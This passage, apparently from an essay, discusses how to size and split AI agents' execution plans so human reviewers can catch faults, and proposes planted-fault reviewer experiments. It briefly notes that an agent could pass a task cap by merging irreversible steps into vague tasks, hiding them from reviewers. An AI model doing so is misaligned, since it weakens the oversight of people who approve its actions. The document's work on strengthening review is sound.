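Wu and colleagues also measured 10,803 public templates for n8n, a tool for building automated workflows by connecting boxes. The median template has 17 nodes, and the middle half have between 12 and 25, so a cap of 25 would affect about a quarter of them. But the median number of arcs is only 12, and connecting 17 nodes takes at least 16. Many of the nodes must be something other than connected steps, perhaps notes or attachments, so the processes themselves are probably smaller. Also, 24% of the templates contain a loop, so those templates aren't plain dependency graphs.

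*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) measures a plan by its depth, the number of tasks in the longest chain, and its breadth, the number of tasks divided by the depth. The database plan has a depth of 18 and a breadth of 2. According to the paper, errors should build up in deep plans, and broad plans should be difficult for a language model because it has to write them as text. These are reasons an agent might fail, and they may not apply to a person looking at a drawing.

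The number of possible orders, another candidate, is a poor measure of difficulty for readers, because graphs at both extremes are easy to understand. The eight-operation graphs in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* allow anything from one order, when the operations form a chain, to 40,320, when none depends on another. To understand the graph with 40,320 orders, a reader only needs to know that the order doesn't matter.

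Reader ratings don't give a clear limit either. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated graphs of seven runs by scientific agents. The largest graph, with 23 nodes, got 2 out of 5 for how easy it was to interpret, but one with 21 nodes got a 5. On average, the experts rated the graphs 4.29 for usability, compared with 2.51 for raw logs.

Other tools simplify graphs for their readers. *AgentTrails* (2026) merges several runs of an agent into one graph and lets the user fade or remove steps that appear in few of them. This makes the agent's usual steps easier to see, and the paper also suggests using the filter to find unusual ones. A reviewer should be careful with the filter because it can hide the step they most need to see, such as deleting the backups in one run out of ten.

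### For and against a fixed cap

A company might cap each page of an agent's plan at 20 tasks, mainly for practical reasons. Anyone can count tasks, and the company can tell the agent about the cap before it writes the plan. The cap also protects reviewers from the plans of several hundred lines that some developers already get, which people are likely to skim. The exact number is uncertain, but a cap between 15 and 25 is close to the 17 to 19 tasks that the converted limits allow for a graph like the database plan. If the company waits for better evidence before setting a cap, the agent will decide how much reviewers have to read.

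Opponents can reply that no experiment supports 20 over 12 or 40, and that a long chain may be easier to review than a shorter tangle. Their more serious objection is that a cap changes what agents write. The agent could get the database plan down to 23 tasks, within a cap of 25, by merging groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Merged into | Tasks saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | Analyze old database | 3 |
| 15–17 | Clean customer data | 2 |
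| 20–23 | Copy data | 3 |
| 26–28 | Run tests | 2 |
| 33–36 | Clean up | 3 |

The shorter plan would be easier to read, but it would no longer show three of the five marked tasks separately, because they would be merged into "clean customer data" and "clean up".

Moving tasks to subdiagrams keeps them in the plan but carries risks. Chen and colleagues found faults in which one workflow calls another without passing it an input it needs. Each graph looks correct on its own, so the fault appears only when somebody puts them together. A cap per page also doesn't limit the total amount to review. The split version of the database plan meets any reasonable cap, yet it has 18 more elements than the original.

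Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same dilemma in reviewing finished work. Lists detailed enough to show errors overwhelmed readers, while summaries could hide errors in individual steps. Participants wanted an overview from which they could open the details, which a top page with subdiagrams provides. But some missed information because they didn't open all the evidence, and this could happen with subdiagrams too.

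A cap of about 20 tasks seems reasonable as a warning, but not as a hard limit. Mendling and colleagues similarly suggested that drawing tools could warn people about large process diagrams. When a plan exceeds the cap, someone should review it and decide whether to split it, leave it whole or have the agent plan a smaller job. The agent shouldn't be allowed to get under the cap by merging an irreversible task with another task.

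For the person who approves the database plan, two pages may be better than seven, because there is only one boundary to keep in mind. A cut between tasks 18 and 19 gives two pages of 18 tasks each, with 30 elements on the first and 28 on the second. The first page contains all the preparation, and the second contains everything from blocking the old database to deleting it. The company could also have the agent stop after the first page, so that the reviewer sees its results before approving the second.

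### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A company that reviews many plans can measure its limit by planting faults in graphs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks and recording how often reviewers find them and how long each review takes.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, offer a partial model. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Two plans were correct, one had an incorrect step, one lacked a step and one had irrelevant steps. Participants wrote down what was wrong, and the researchers compared these comments with the planted faults, so rejecting a faulty plan over a nonexistent fault didn't count as finding the real one.

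The experiment can't show how size affects detection, because every plan but the warm-up had six steps. Each kind of fault also appeared in only one plan, so nobody can tell whether a fault was hard to find or the plan was hard to read. To avoid that problem, a test of size has to put the same faults in graphs of every size.

One way is to write eight fragments of ten tasks, each with one fault, and embed each fragment in larger graphs of 20, 40 and 80 tasks. These faults would suit the database plan:

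- Leave out task 14, so that the agent changes the data without knowing whether the backup works.
- Let task 31 follow task 25 instead of task 29, so that customers hear about the switch before it happens.
- Add a task that sends the customer list to an outside testing company.
- Add a second, unnecessary copy of the payments.

The results for each kind of fault should be kept separate, because size may not affect all of them equally. Its effect on language models varies with the kind of fault. In *StepBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol put the steps in exactly the right order for 87% of two-step procedures but only 33% of those with nine or more steps, though some of its other orders may also have been valid. Yet Gemini 3 Flash detected incorrect steps more often in long procedures than in short ones (80% at nine or more steps, 69% at four).

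The number of reviews depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Suppose it wants to distinguish 80% detection at one size from 60% at another. The usual formula is:

```
reviews per size = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.60)²
                 = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04
                 = 78.4, or about 80
```

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The products in the middle measure how much chance affects each detection rate. Smaller differences require more reviews, and distinguishing 80% from 70% would take about 290 per size. With 20 reviews per size, a company could reliably detect only a drop at least as large as one from 80% to 40%.

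Forty reviewers can provide 80 reviews per size if each reviews two faulty graphs of every size. Each person should see each fragment only once, and the size of the graph it appears in should vary from person to person. Each reviewer should also get a correct graph of every size, with all the graphs in random order. Otherwise, someone who objects to everything would get a perfect score. That makes 12 graphs per person, which is too many for one sitting if four or five of them are large. The calculation is only approximate because reviews by the same person aren't fully independent. But since everyone reviews every size, a few unusually good reviewers can't make one size look easier than another.

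The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Tasks | Faults found | Median time | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 20 | 80% | 8 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 40 | 60% | 11 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 80 | 45% | 13 minutes | 10 seconds |

These reviewers give every task the same attention in graphs of up to 20 tasks. In larger graphs, they spend less time on each task and find fewer faults. The company could set its limit at 20 tasks for now and test graphs of 30 next. It could also ask reviewers to spend at least 16 minutes on a graph of 40 tasks and see whether fault detection recovers. If it does, the problem was haste, and a longer review might work as well as a smaller graph. Otherwise, the problem is probably the graph's size.

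A company can use the same setup to test alternatives to a limit. Ghosh and colleagues asked some participants to name an assumption behind a step of the plan and others to consider what would happen if an important step failed. Participants asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those asked about failure, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. The company could try the question about assumptions on its 40-task graphs before deciding to split them.
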